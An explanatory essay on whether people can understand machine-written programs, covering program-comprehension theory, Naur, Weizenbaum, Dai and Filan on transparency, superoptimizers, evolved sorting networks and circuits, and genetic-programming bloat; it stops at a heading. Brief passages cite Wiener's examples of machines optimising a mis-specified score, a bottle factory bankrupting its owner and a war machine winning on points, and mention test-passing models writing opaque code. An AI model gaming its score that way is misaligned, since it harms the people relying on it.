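# Can people understand programs written by AI?

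## What it means to understand a program

A machine-written program is one whose text a machine chose, either by searching through candidate programs or by using a language model. Such programs have existed since the 1950s, and people have long expected that machines able to program would write programs that the machines' makers could not understand. Some people now expect machine-written code to become impossible for people to understand. Others expect it to stay readable because current systems learned to program from code that people wrote. Still others think the question will stop mattering because nobody will need to read the code.

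All of these positions depend on the word "understand", which is vague. Researchers use the term "program comprehension" for working out what a program does, how and why, well enough for the task at hand. Someone who has to change the tax rate in an invoicing program needs to know much less about it than someone who has to find its security holes. Wyrich (2023) complained in *Source Code Comprehension* that the field still had no agreed definition after some fifty years of theory, and that each experiment in effect measured whatever its own tasks tested. He defined comprehension as the "degree of accomplishment in inferring the meaning of source code", judged against the task a developer is pursuing. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) adopts this definition. So the claim that nobody understands some program is incomplete unless it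 includes the task they need to understand it for.

### Source code, machine code and compilers

People write programs as source code, which is text in a programming language such as C or Python. A processor runs only machine code, a string of numbers that encode small operations, like copying a value or adding two values. A compiler is a program that translates source code into machine code.

Here is a complete function in C, from the course notes COMS 4995 Advanced Systems Programming's *x86-64 Assembly*:

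```c
long sum(long a, long b) {
    return a + b;
}
```

It takes two whole numbers and returns their total. The compiler gcc turns it into 29 bytes of machine code that copy both numbers out to memory and back before adding them. With light optimisation switched on, gcc needs only nine bytes:

```
f3 0f 1e fa 48 8d 04 37 c3
```

Few programmers could read that line. Those who need to inspect machine code use assembly, a notation that gives each instruction a short name. In assembly, the nine bytes are three instructions. The middle one adds the two numbers and is called `lea`, for "load effective address". It is meant for calculating positions in memory, but the compiler uses it here because it can add the numbers and put the answer in the right place in one step. A reader who relied on the name would wrongly expect a memory address.

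The names `a` and `b` are also lost. Machine code has no variable names or types, as Stanford Computer Science's *Introduction to Assembly* explains, so the translation removes much of what a human reader relies on. Anyone who still has the three lines of C still has that information.

### Two ways for a machine to write a program

A compiler starts from a program that a person has written. Producing a program from only a statement of what someone wants is harder, and machines do it in two main ways.

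Program search generates candidate programs, runs them and keeps the ones that score well, without human code to imitate. To find a program that returns the largest number in a list, a search might combine operations such as "compare", "copy" and "go to the next item" more or less at random, try each result on a few hundred lists, count the right answers, and then make small changes to the best candidates and try again. Unless somebody adds clarity to the score, the search selects programs only for right answers, regardless of how their operations are arranged.

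*Knowledge as Code* (Monperrus, 2026) describes two widely used numerical libraries that come close to this. During installation, ATLAS times many versions of the standard linear algebra operations and builds the library from the fastest. FFTW does much the same for Fourier transforms, which break a signal into frequencies. The same procedure can pick different code on a different computer. Both libraries search only among variants of methods that people designed, but no person decides which variant is used.

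A language model is a neural network trained to continue text, including source code, most of which people wrote. Given a request and perhaps part of a program, it predicts the next token (a word, a piece of a word or a symbol), adds it to the text, and repeats. The model does not change while a programmer works with it. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (Burke, 2026) explains that its apparent memory is earlier text that the software feeds back in. A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it edit files, run tests and repeat these steps until the task is done.

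The two methods partly overlap. Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning, which rewards results, such as passing tests, rather than resemblance to examples. This puts the models under some of the same pressure as a search.

### Four levels of understanding

Carsten Schulte, who studies the teaching of computing, developed the Block Model to describe what a reader has to understand about an existing program. *Fostering Program Comprehension in Novice Programmers*, by Izu, Schulte and colleagues, explains the model in detail. Its four levels are single elements, blocks of lines that belong together, relations between blocks, and the program as a whole. At each level, the reader can ask about the text itself, what happens when it runs, and what it is for.

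The following ten-line function combines several of their teaching examples. `t` is a list of `n` numbers, and C counts the items from zero.

```c
double report(double *t, int n) {
    double b = t[0];
    for (int i = 1; i < n; i = i + 1) {
        if (t[i] > b) {
            b = t[i];
        }
    }
    double r = 1.8 * b + 32;
    return r;
}
```

At the level of single elements, the reader has to know that `i = i + 1` is an instruction to raise `i` by one, not an equation. One level up, lines 3 to 7 form a block that goes through the list and replaces `b` whenever it reaches a bigger number. An experienced programmer recognises this as "find the largest" at a glance, without working through each step.

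The relations between blocks are easier to miss. The loop can start at item 1 only because line 2 has already dealt with item 0, and line 8 depends on the value the loop leaves in `b`. The function also mishandles an empty list, because line 2 reads an item that does not exist. Every line looks fine by itself, so a reader sees the problem only by asking what line 2 requires of the list that the rest of the program passes in.

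Understanding a program also includes knowing its overall purpose. The function returns 95 for the list 20, 24, 23, 35, 30, 35. A reader can know every step that leads to this result and still not know what the function is for. It returns the highest of a set of temperatures, converted from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Temperature isn't mentioned in the code, so the reader has to recognise 1.8 and 32 or ask someone. In Izu and colleagues' view, the purpose of any program comes from outside it. They also describe a problem teachers will recognise, in which students who are asked what a piece of code is for recite its steps instead.

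Readers can work through these levels from the bottom up or from the top down. According to Wyrich's history, one early theory held that programmers group statements into chunks and then group those into bigger chunks. A rival theory held that they guess what the program does and then look for signs, called beacons, that confirm the guess. Later researchers combined the two. A good name is a beacon. If the function had been called `hottest_in_fahrenheit`, most people would have started from its purpose and only checked the lines against it. This quick way of reading depends on the code following habits that the reader shares, which is one reason it matters so much whether a machine learned from human code.

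### Naur's theory of the program

A reader can know what a program does and what it is for without knowing why it was written that way. For example, this function finds the largest value before converting to Fahrenheit, though converting every reading first would give the same answer. The author may have wanted to avoid the extra multiplications, or the function may have reported Celsius until somebody added line 8 for an American customer. The code would be the same in either case, but the reason could affect what someone decides to do the next time the function has to change.

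In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the main product of programming is a theory held by the programmers, and that the program text and documentation are secondary. He used "theory" in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense, in which a person has a theory of something if they can do it and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program can say which part of the world each piece of its text corresponds to and why that piece is the way it is. They can also see how a new demand fits with what the program already does.

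Naur's main example is a compiler written by group A. Group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on another computer, and had the full annotated program text, extensive written design discussion and personal advice from group A. In several major cases, group B still proposed patches that ignored facilities already in the compiler, although the documentation discussed them at length. Members of group A spotted the problems instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's guidance. About ten years later, the original structure was still visible, but the additions had made it useless. Naur's other example is a factory-monitoring system of around 200,000 lines. The programmers who diagnosed its faults had worked on it for years and relied almost entirely on their own knowledge and the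 annotated program text. They could not think of any other documentation that would help them.

Naur called a program dead once the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if the program keeps running and producing useful results. He wrote that rebuilding the theory from documentation alone was "strictly impossible". His evidence is too weak to show that. It consists of anecdotes, his own or passed on by people with first-hand contact, in which readers of documents did worse than people who knew the design. Naur himself softened the point almost at once, calling revival costly and likely to produce a theory that differs from the original. It is much easier to accept the weaker claim that program text and documents leave out things people need when a program has to change.

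He also argued that fitting a new demand into an old program takes a sense of which things are similar. In his view, nobody can reduce that sense to rules, even in principle, just as nobody can write down the criteria for recognising a face. Machines have since learned to recognise faces without anyone writing down the criteria, so his argument may apply more to what a document can hold than to what a machine can learn.

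Donald Knuth's literate programming, in which the programmer writes the code and an essay about it as one text, rests instead on the belief that good prose can convey the theory. Burke presents Naur's and Knuth's views as competing schools, and coding agents have revived the dispute. Burke reasons that because the model learns nothing during a session, Naur's view implies that the theory stays entirely with the human programmer. Monperrus starts from almost the same fact, that agents remember nothing from one session to the next, but concludes that the theory must be mainly in the code. But it follows only that an agent would have to look for the theory in the code, where someone must already have put it. Monperrus also grants that the reasons behind a choice cannot be executed and have to go into comments and documentation, which running the program does not check.

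Naur's term "dead program" doesn't quite fit a program found by search, because it implies that a team once knew why the program was built as it was, and there may never have been such a team.

### Three senses of "incomprehensible"

People who call a program incomprehensible can mean quite different things, and they can easily switch between these meanings mid-argument.

When people say they don't understand a program, they often mean that its individual lines are hard to read, even for a competent reader. A common example is a spreadsheet formula with conditions nested six deep and references to cells like AF12. Programmers sometimes make code hard to read on purpose, which is called obfuscation. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) describes it as keeping a program's behaviour the same while making the code harder to understand, for instance by replacing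 meaningful names with short, uninformative ones. Code that is hard to read may still have a simple explanation. The nine bytes of machine code above are hard to read, but "it adds two numbers" explains them completely.

Other programs can be read line by line, but nobody knows how the whole system works or why it was built that way. An example is a payroll system that a company has patched for twenty years, with special cases for a pension scheme that closed long ago and an agreement nobody can find. Any programmer on the staff can read any one rule. Naur's compiler, which was written entirely by people, seems to have ended up in a similar state. Oertel and colleagues use the term "cognitive debt", taken from earlier work, for the gap between how well people understand a system and how well they need to understand it for their work on it.

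Finally, a program can lack a shorter explanation, meaning that nobody knows an account of why it works that is simpler than running it. Parts of a climate model are like this. The equations come from physics textbooks, but, as Monperrus points out, the model also contains constants that no textbook gives. Modellers find them by running the model and adjusting the values until the results agree with the observed climate. The best explanation for a constant's exact value may be that the model's results matched the observations when it was used. Having tidy code or being able to ask the people who wrote it doesn't help. A program may not lack a shorter explanation forever, since somebody may find one later.

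### Which systems came first

A prediction about "the first AI systems that write code" is also ambiguous because "first" can refer to at least three kinds of machine. If two people have different kinds in mind, they can disagree about whether the prediction came true and both be right.

The prediction could refer to compilers. The Stanford slides label C code "programmer generated" and machine code "gcc generated", which, taken literally, makes a compiler a machine that writes code. Few people today would call gcc an AI, and its output is a translation of code a person wrote. If compilers count, the prediction came true in the sense that the output is hard to read, but this has done very little harm. Most programmers never look at the output because they can read the source code, which is a shorter explanation of it.

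A program found by search may have no human-written original. Anyone who wants to explain it then has to work from the program itself, which could be hard to read and have no explanation shorter than the program. How often early search programs produced such programs is a historical question.

If "first" means language models, the worry changes again. A model that learned from human code is likely to write familiar-looking lines, with sensible names and the usual idioms, so a competent reader can probably follow any single page. But there may be no person who holds the theory. A coding agent can add parts to a system faster than anyone works out how they fit together, and the system can end up like the old payroll program even though it hasn't been patched for twenty years.

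## The case that machine-written programs will be beyond human understanding

The oldest argument for this view is that understanding may come too late. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) accepted that people might be able to understand any machine they built "sooner or later". But he worried that this could take longer than the machine needed to finish its work, perhaps by years or generations, just as a driver can see a wall and still react too slowly to avoid it. He concluded that people's understanding of a machine had to improve as fast as the machine's performance.

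Wiener's main evidence came from programs that learned to play checkers. The simplest kind of game-playing machine gives fixed weights to things like the value of the pieces and how freely they can move, then plays the legal move with the highest total. A learning machine also stops from time to time to calculate which weights would have best matched the wins in its past games, and then continues with those weights. According to Wiener, such machines could clearly beat the person who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of training, sometimes with unforeseen tactics.

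Every part of such a program can be easy to read. Suppose the machine arrives at a weight of 0.3 for each square that a piece could move to. Anyone can read the number, but the only known reason for it may be that it fitted the games the machine won. The program then has no explanation shorter than the program itself, much like a climate model with adjusted constants. Even so, Wiener could explain one of the machines' faults. He wrote that they played endgames clumsily because most of them used the same strategy on a nearly empty board as on a full one. A programmer could fix that without knowing why any particular weight had its value.

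Wiener was writing about machines that are already running. In one of his examples, a factory set to produce as many bottles as possible bankrupts its owner, who learns too late that it should have stopped six months earlier. Source code does nothing until somebody runs it, so people can read it first, but they may not want to wait. If a coding agent writes 5,000 lines a day and a careful reviewer gets through 300 lines an hour, each day's output takes about two working days to review, and the backlog grows. Phillip Mortimer argued at the QCon London software conference that people can't review AI-generated code at scale (InfoQ, 2026). If he is right, people will use programs before they understand them, as Wiener feared, even if every line is ordinary.

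### Systems that outgrow their programmers

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum thought that people were already unable to understand large programs that they had written themselves. His book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) has a chapter on "incomprehensible programs", which a Eurozine essay quotes at length (first published in German as *50 Jahre Black Box*, Merkur, 2017). Much of this argument had already appeared in his article *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972), which described how organisations build their largest systems. Teams of programmers work on them for many years, and most of the original members have left by the time anyone uses the result. So, just when people begin to rely on a system, no single person or small group can understand how it works inside. His examples included target selection systems in Vietnam and the Pentagon's war games, and he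 believed that some compilers and operating systems had also become too hard for any person or small group to understand.

Weizenbaum didn't think this was true of every complicated program. Mathlab, which could do more applied mathematics than many applied mathematicians, was based on explicit theories. A user who thought one of its answers was wrong had either found a bug or was disagreeing with a piece of mathematics. The military systems had no such theory. He called them patchworks of programming techniques, put together to make the systems work. He complained that nobody understood them as a whole, but didn't claim that their individual lines were hard to read.

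Marvin Minsky, an AI researcher, described a related problem in his 1967 essay *Why Programming Is a Good Medium*, which Weizenbaum's book quotes. Minsky called it a superstition that writing a program requires a clear and precise idea of what it should do. He argued that as a program grows, its parts interact in ways the programmer didn't foresee, and that once several people work on it from separate terminals, none of them understands all of it. In the passage that Eurozine quotes, he replied "There isn't any one programmer" to the common saying that a computer only does what its programmer told it to do.

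Weizenbaum expected that decisions would come to be based on criteria nobody knew, and that the systems would become "immune to change", because anyone who altered a system substantially without understanding it would probably break it. People could then only add to it, as they did with Naur's compiler. He seems to have overstated how hard such systems are to change. In 1987 he said he didn't think anyone could ever properly comprehend programs like Globus, a simulation of the world economy with about 10,000 lines of code. The Firefox browser has about ten million lines, according to Eurozine, and its programmers release a new version every few weeks. They evidently don't need to understand all of Firefox to change part of it safely enough.

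Weizenbaum also presented these systems as Wiener's prediction come true, but the causes are different. Wiener's machines altered their own play faster than people could follow. Weizenbaum's systems were written slowly by people, who lost track of them because the systems were huge and the programmers left. Weizenbaum's argument therefore suggests that machine authorship could make an existing problem worse, but it doesn't show that machines write less comprehensible programs than people do. A team can stop understanding a system over ten years even if it wrote every line, and a company that has an AI write all the code starts without that understanding. Because a coding agent keeps no memory between sessions, the end of each session also has much the same effect as the original programmer leaving.

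Some readers accepted Weizenbaum's point without sharing his alarm. One reviewer of his book, in a review reposted by akito-fujita (2023), agreed that programs are hard to understand and called this a great shortcoming, but said that people were already aware of it. The reviewer thought that a program would be less dangerous if it could show its line of reasoning and answer questions about its assumptions. Rosenberg (1980) saw trust as the main issue. In *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, a thesis that Weizenbaum supervised, she argued that the less people can understand a computer system, the more they have to trust it.

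### What it costs to make a program understandable

Wiener and Weizenbaum gave reasons why people might fail to understand a program even if everybody wanted them to. Wei Dai, who created the cryptography library Crypto++, gave a reason to think that developers won't try very hard. He was commenting on a post by Daniel Filan of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which the center announced in *Daniel Filan Posts on Mechanistic Transparency for Machine Learning* (2018). A neural network is mechanistically transparent if people understand its internal structure and how it behaves on any input. Dai strongly doubted that research on mechanistic transparency would succeed.

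Dai started from something many programmers know from experience, that it is often easier to write new code than to understand somebody else's, especially if the other person was aiming at something other than clarity. His example came from his own work on Crypto++, which used to include Jean-loup Gailly's code for deflate, a method of compressing data. In a note at the top of the replacement file, *zdeflate.cpp*, Dai explained that he had completely rewritten the code to fix "a bug that I could not figure out". He described the new code as "less clever, but hopefully more understandable and maintainable".

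Dai's next premise was that understandability is slow to judge, and therefore slow to train for. Training makes a huge number of small changes to a network and needs a score to determine which ones help. A computer can often check an answer in a fraction of a second, but finding out whether people can understand something requires a person to try. In a search through a million candidate programs, a single computer that takes one second to test each would finish in under twelve days, while a reader who needs ten minutes for each would take more than eighty years of full-time work.

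He also thought that clearer code performs worse, and he reported that his more understandable compression code was significantly slower than the original. So a developer who wants the most capable system has two reasons to leave understandability out of the training. Dai considered a network with human-level general ability that was trained only for capability. He guessed that anyone who tried to read it as code would find so many modules, with so many interactions, that no team of people could understand it. He compared the result to spaghetti code, which is so tangled that a reader can't follow one part without following the rest. He thought that training for both capability and understandability would be much harder, and maybe impossible.

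Dai argued only that nobody will grasp the program as a whole. He thought Filan's idea might still work on small, separately trained modules, particularly those that matter most for safety. He was also talking about the network itself, not source code that a network writes. His reasoning applies to written code only if developers train the model mainly on whether its programs work. A model that imitates human code picks up some readable habits without anyone having to judge them, but experiments are needed to show how well it keeps those habits when it is trained for results.

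The compression example supports this case less than it first appears to. Dai kept many of Gailly's algorithms and tables, so he probably understood the method well enough, but he could not resolve a bug in one particular version. The old code was hard for him to read, but a shorter explanation of it still existed. He also chose the slower version, which shows that people will sometimes give up speed for code they can maintain.

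Filan's reply was aimed at the cost of judging. He hoped to find some relatively simple quantity that would make a network understandable if the training favoured it. This is a form of regularising, in which a developer subtracts a penalty from the performance score:

score = P − λC

In the score P − λC, P is performance, C measures something unwanted, and λ sets how much C counts. Suppose C is the number of connections between modules. If λ is zero, a tangled program with P = 100 and C = 50 beats a tidier one with P = 90 and C = 10. If λ is 0.5, their scores are 75 and 85, so the tidier program wins without anyone having to read either one.

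It is hard to find the right C. In this example, a search could reduce the number of connections to zero by putting the whole program into one module, which would probably be worse for readers. The penalty has to measure something that improves only when the program becomes easier to follow. Filan said he had some ideas about how to do this and that the world had not thought very hard about it. He also admitted that his academic background might have biased him towards expecting simple mathematics behind intelligence. Even a perfect measure would reduce only the effort of judging programs. The tidier program would still perform ten points worse, and a developer who won't accept that loss will set λ to zero.

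### The comparison with chess and Go

A computer science teacher makes a newer argument for the same conclusion, based on games. The teacher accepts that current models still write in a human style, but says that chess and Go programs also began by imitating people. Later they trained by self-play, playing millions of games against themselves, and began to make moves that even grandmasters struggle to explain. The teacher expects that as developers train coding models for results, the models will likewise lose human habits of clarity and find shortcuts that "work well and read terribly". Programmers would then have to study programs roughly as physicists study nature, by experiment and at great expense.

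Games are good evidence for only part of this case. A move in Go is a stone placed on one of 361 points, and anyone who knows the rules can read it. When DeepMind's AlphaGo played move 37 against Lee Sedol in 2016, people could see where the stone was but not why it was a good place. *What computers shouldn’t do*, a set of University of St Andrews lecture notes on Weizenbaum, makes a similar point about chess, that someone may know how Deep Blue works and still not know why it made a particular move against Garry Kasparov. These examples suggest that machines may find programs that have no shorter explanation. They are weak evidence about whether the individual lines will be hard to read, because moves in these games are always easy to read.

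A more direct reason to expect lines that are hard to read is that machines may not write in languages made for people. Cass, who spoke at a webinar described in Slashdot's *Will AI Force Source Code to Evolve*, called high-level languages such as Python "a tool for human beings". He asked what would happen if people let machines directly write intermediate code, the form a compiler uses between source code and machine code. A reader would then be like someone who has gcc's nine bytes but has never seen the three lines of C. Cass still expected programmers to select algorithms and make other design choices, and he thought the code would have to be able to explain what it was doing.

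### What plays the part of the score

Self-play works because the rules of a game determine who has won, a computer can apply them millions of times with little computation, and winning is the only aim. Software needs a substitute, and the obvious one is a set of tests, perhaps with measurements of speed and memory use. For some programs, this comes close to a game's score. A sorting routine is correct if its output is in order and contains the same items as its input, and correct routines can then be ranked by speed. Programs produced by evolution or search are therefore a natural place to look for code that no person would write.

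Most software is harder to score. The temperature function `report` would pass any number of tests on lists that contain readings and still mishandle an empty one. Somebody has to decide what it should do with an empty list, and more practice won't settle that. Developers could have one model write tests meant to break another model's programs, which would supply something like the improving opponent in self-play, but they would still need to specify which answers are right. Wiener saw this problem in machines that learn from war games. He warned that if the rules for winning don't match what a country wants, the machine may win "a nominal victory on points" while sacrificing everything the country cares about.

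An incomplete score makes machines less likely to become as dominant at programming in general as they are at Go, but it doesn't make their code any clearer. A model trained only to pass tests could still write very strange programs, and people would have more reason to read them because of the gaps in the tests.

### Code has to change

A move in a game, such as move 37, is finished once a player has made it. People change programs for years, for example to handle a new tax rate, so part of what makes a program good is how easily someone can change it. A chess player may also gain if the opponent can't work out what a move is for, whereas a programmer who baffles the next programmer makes that person's job harder. UC Davis' *Coding for Two Audiences* describes a project by the computer scientist Prem Devanbu, who says that a program has two audiences, people and computers.

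The teacher who made the comparison with games answers that whoever needs a change can always bring back the AI that wrote the program, so nobody has to add comments or keep the code readable for human maintainers. Mortimer goes further and treats code as disposable. According to InfoQ, he argued that AI makes all code "write-only", a term for code so complex or badly structured that only its author, if anyone, can understand or modify it. He thinks this is bearable because rewriting such code becomes easier than debugging it.

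Having the model that wrote a program work on it again is of limited help, because the model has to learn the program from scratch. It will probably do better if the program's structure is clear, so developers who want their agents to maintain large systems have a reason to care about clarity even if no person ever reads the code. People will benefit from this only to the extent that the same things make code hard for both them and the models.

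Rewriting a program also requires a description of what it should do. Dai could replace Gailly's code because deflate is a published format, so he could check the new version against it. For something like the old payroll program, the only complete description may be the code itself. An agent that rewrites it from the tests will keep the behaviour that the tests cover, but it may drop the special case for the closed pension scheme, and nobody would notice until a pensioner complained.

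## What the first program-writing machines produced

In the 1950s, "automatic programming" meant roughly what people now call compiling. Programmers wrote in machine code or a notation close to it, so a program that produced machine code from formulas seemed to be doing their job. IBM's FORTRAN compiler, released in 1957, turned lines like `Y = A*X + B` into instructions for the IBM 704 computer. The output was hard to read. John Backus, who led the team that built the compiler, later recalled that they were astonished by how it sometimes rearranged calculations to make them faster, in ways they would not have thought of themselves.

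People still came to run compiled programs without reading the machine code. They could read the source instead and work out by hand what `Y` should be for a few values of `X`. The compiler also applied the same fixed rules to every program. If its rule for multiplication was wrong, many programs would give wrong answers and somebody would notice, so each program that worked gave people some reason to trust the next one. This trust has never been complete. Compilers have bugs, and programmers who suspect one still read the assembly. Researchers have also built a few compilers with proofs that they translate correctly.

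Program search gives people much less basis for judging a program. The search builds each program from scratch, so one good result is little evidence that the next will be good.

### Massalin's superoptimizer

Massalin's *Superoptimizer*, published in 1987, describes a program that looks for the shortest machine code for a given function. The program starts with working machine code and generates every sequence of instructions from a chosen set, first one instruction long, then two, and so on, until a sequence gives the same answers as the original.

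One of Massalin's functions returns the sign of a whole number, which is 1 for a positive number, -1 for a negative number and 0 for zero. A C compiler of the time produced nine instructions for it. Massalin thought that most programmers working in assembly would need eight and that clever ones could do it in six. The search found four:

```
(x in d0)
add.l  d0,d0    | add d0 to itself
subx.l d1,d1    | subtract (d1 + Carry) from d1
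negx.l d0       | put (0 - d0 - Carry) into d0
addx.l d1,d1    | add (d1 + Carry) to d1
(signum(x) in d1)
```

`d0` and `d1` are registers, places in the processor that each hold a 32-bit number. The carry is a single extra bit. An addition sets it to 1 if the result is too big for 32 bits, and a subtraction sets it to 1 if it has to borrow. The processor stores negative numbers with a 1 as their leftmost bit, so doubling a negative number pushes that 1 out into the carry. Here is what happens for 5, -5 and 0:

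| Instruction | x = 5 | x = -5 | x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `add.l d0,d0` | d0 = 10, carry 0 | d0 = -10, carry 1 | d0 = 0, carry 0 |
| `subx.l d1,d1` | d1 = 0, carry 0 | d1 = -1, carry 1 | d1 = 0, carry 0 |
| `negx.l d0` | d0 = -10, carry 1 | d0 = 9, carry 1 | d0 = 0, carry 0 |
| `addx.l d1,d1` | d1 = 1, carry 0 | d1 = -1, carry 1 | d1 = 0, carry 0 |

After the first instruction, the carry shows whether `x` is negative. The second instruction subtracts `d1` from itself, so the earlier value of `d1` doesn't matter, and the result is -1 if `x` is negative and 0 otherwise. The program never uses the -10 or the 9 that the third instruction calculates. It uses only the carry, which that instruction sets to 1 when `x` isn't zero. The last instruction doubles `d1` and adds the carry, which gives 0 + 0 + 1 for 5, -1 - 1 + 1 for -5, and 0 for 0.

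This program is hard to read even with a comment on every line, because a programmer expects to find a comparison with zero and there isn't one. Massalin worked out a shorter explanation in a paragraph, but it needs one small correction. Massalin wrote that the third instruction sets the carry if and only if `d0` isn't zero. But doubling the most negative 32-bit number, -2,147,483,648, leaves 0 in `d0`. The program still gives the right answer, because the carry from the earlier steps makes the third instruction borrow.

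The superoptimizer's tests would not have covered that case. To save time, it ran each candidate on a few inputs instead of trying to prove it correct. For the sign function, these were -1,000, 0 and 456, followed by every number from -1,024 to 1,024. It could test 50,000 candidates a second this way, while an earlier version that compared programs logically managed about 40. Massalin checked the results by hand and had not yet found a wrong one. A post by Cox, also called *Superoptimizer* (2008), likewise points out that passing the tests doesn't guarantee a match but that a person can check the result analytically.

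Another of Massalin's examples converts two decimal digits, stored separately, into an ordinary binary number. With its digits stored separately, 42 is held in the processor as 4 × 16 + 2, or 66. The program the search found divides the 4 × 16, or 64, by 8 and subtracts the result from 66 three times, which gives 42. Massalin explained this with algebra. If the digits are H and L, the program calculates 16H + L - 6H, which is 10H + L. Massalin also noticed that the same short sequences of instructions kept appearing in different results, and hoped to collect them for programmers to use. Developers later used a faster superoptimizer to find such sequences and added some to gcc, an ordinary compiler, as fixed rules.

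### Hillis's sorting networks

A superoptimizer tries every program up to a certain length, which limits it to very short programs. Simulated evolution tries only variations on the candidates that have done best so far. The computer scientist Daniel Hillis used it to search for sorting networks, which are fixed lists of steps that each compare two positions and swap their contents if they are in the wrong order. Three steps are enough to sort three items: compare positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2 again. The first two steps move the largest item to the end, and the last step sorts the other two.

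Sorting sixteen items is much harder. A general method published in 1962 needed 65 of these steps, called exchanges, and its inventors guessed that nobody could do better. By 1969, people had got down to 60. *Co-evolving parasites improve simulated evolution as an optimization procedure* (Hillis, 1990) reported that his first searches, with 65,536 networks at a time, got down only to 65 exchanges. Most of the test lists had become too easy to show which networks were better. So Hillis made the test lists evolve too, and scored each group of lists by how many a network failed to sort. With these "parasites", the search found a network with 61 exchanges. A model trained to write programs that pass another model's tests would learn in a similar way.

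The search also had some help from people. Most of the best known networks begin with the same 32 exchanges, and Hillis started all of his networks with those exchanges, though the population could still change them.

Such a network is easy to check. If it sorts every possible list of 0s and 1s, it will sort any list, and with 16 positions there are only 65,536 such lists to try. Passing this test proves that a network sorts without showing why it does. Hillis printed a diagram of the 61 exchanges but didn't explain why they work.

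Five years later, in *Close to the Singularity*, Hillis described looking at an evolved program that put words into alphabetical order. "I'm unable to tell you how it works," he said. He made the same point in *Recreating evolution inside a computer*, a Web of Stories interview recorded in 2016. He said he could see every line of his evolved sorting programs but had no story to explain why the instructions sorted numbers.

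The programs Hillis described in 1995 may not include the 61-exchange network from 1990. He said he started from random instructions and ended with a program much more efficient than any he could have written by hand. The 1990 network started with 32 familiar exchanges and was one exchange longer than the best one designed by a person. Hillis didn't describe any long attempt to analyse the programs, so his statements show that an expert couldn't see how they worked by looking at them, but not that no explanation exists.

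Hillis wasn't very worried about this. He said that airline passengers already trust a pilot whose mind nobody can explain, and that he had more confidence in the pilot than in the carefully engineered aeroplane. People would need that kind of trust to use a program that flies an aeroplane, because nobody can test it in every situation it might meet, whereas anyone can test a sorting network completely.

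### Thompson's circuit

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes how Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used an evolutionary search to design a circuit directly on a chip. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections software can change. The search chose the 1,800 bits that configured a 10 by 10 corner of the grid.

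The circuit had to distinguish a tone of 1,000 cycles a second from one of 10,000 by giving a high voltage for one and a low voltage for the other. Thompson didn't provide a clock, which would have made this easy. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, so the cells had to measure intervals about 100,000 times longer than their own reaction time. The search started with 50 random strings and ran for 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks. By the end, the circuit switched cleanly between the two voltages.

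Thompson then tried to find out which cells the circuit needed. First he traced the connections back from the output and ruled out everything that had no path to it. Then he held the outputs of individual cells constant to see whether the circuit still worked. Only 32 of the 100 cells mattered, including some he had already ruled out. One of these had an output that connected to nothing, yet the circuit worked much worse when he held that output constant. He suggested that such cells might affect their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling.

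A diagram is the closest thing a circuit has to source code, but a reader could follow every connection in this one and still be wrong about what the circuit does. The circuit worked perfectly over the 10-degree temperature range that occurred during the search, but started to make errors outside it. When Thompson moved the design to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent, although another 100 generations of evolution restored it.

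Researchers later studied the circuit much further and partly explained it. They expected to see something counting or oscillating while the input was high, but the circuit was completely still. Within 200 nanoseconds of the input going low again, its output correctly indicated how long the input had been high. Neither simulations nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced this. The researchers could explain how most of the circuit turned a tiny difference in its starting state into a steady output. They also found that the apparently unconnected cells mattered because they lay next to the paths of signals whose timing was critical. They could not explain how the length of the input produced the tiny difference. Their best guess was that some electric charge slowly built up or leaked away.

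Part of the circuit still had no shorter explanation, but the researchers had learned enough to address an engineer's likely worry that such a strange device could work for months and then suddenly go wrong. Their analysis showed that each high half of the input wave reset the whole circuit to the same logical state, which made such faults very unlikely.

Other evolved circuits were also hard to explain. According to Salon's *When machines breed* (2004), the researchers Bird and Layzell evolved oscillators and found that even the designs that followed the rules were often impossible to explain when analysed later. Ordinary software should be less prone to this, because digital computers are built to give the same answers at any room temperature. But a search that scores programs by speed can still favour one because of some detail of the processor, and a reader won't find that detail in the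 code.

### Useless code in genetic programming

Genetic programming, which John Koza developed from the late 1980s, applies simulated evolution to whole programs or formulas. The computer creates new ones mainly by swapping pieces between two successful parents. Koza found that the results usually worked but were a mess inside. A common reason is that they contain a lot of code that does nothing. Suppose a search is looking for a formula that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. It might produce

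```
1.8*c + 32 + (c - c)*(c*c + 7)
```

The last part is always zero, so the formula is correct, and removing that part would not raise its score. In long runs, such code often keeps growing without improving the score. People who work on genetic programming call this bloat.

Researchers have proposed several causes. One is that useless code protects a program from harmful changes. If one program has 10 operations that all matter, and another has the same 10 plus 90 that don't, a random change to one operation will always affect something important in the first program but only one time in ten in the second. The padded program therefore has more offspring that still work, and they inherit the padding. Another is that there are many more long programs than short ones that do any particular thing, so a search is more likely to find a long one.

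These programs are hard to read, but much of the difficulty can come from pieces that don't affect the answers. A person or another program can remove them by deleting pieces one at a time and putting back any whose removal changes the answers on test inputs. This may also remove something that matters only for inputs nobody tried. After this trimming, the Celsius formula would need no explanation.

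A simple remedy for bloat is to subtract a penalty for length from the score. This removes the padding, but length is a poor measure of how hard a program is to understand. Shortening a program helps its readers up to a point, then starts to remove things they rely on. The superoptimizer, which searched for the shortest possible program, produced a sign function with no visible comparison in it.

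Evolved programs can also have good explanations that aren't visible in their text. In one set of experiments, a search evolved rules for a row of cells that could each be black or white. The whole row had to turn whichever colour was more common at the start, although each cell could respond to only a few of its neighbours. Each rule was a table that gave a cell's next colour for every possible neighbourhood. The researchers didn't get far by reading the tables, but when they watched the rows change, they saw boundaries between differently patterned regions move and collide. They could explain how the best rules worked by treating these boundaries as particles that carried information along the row.

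### The five-state busy beaver

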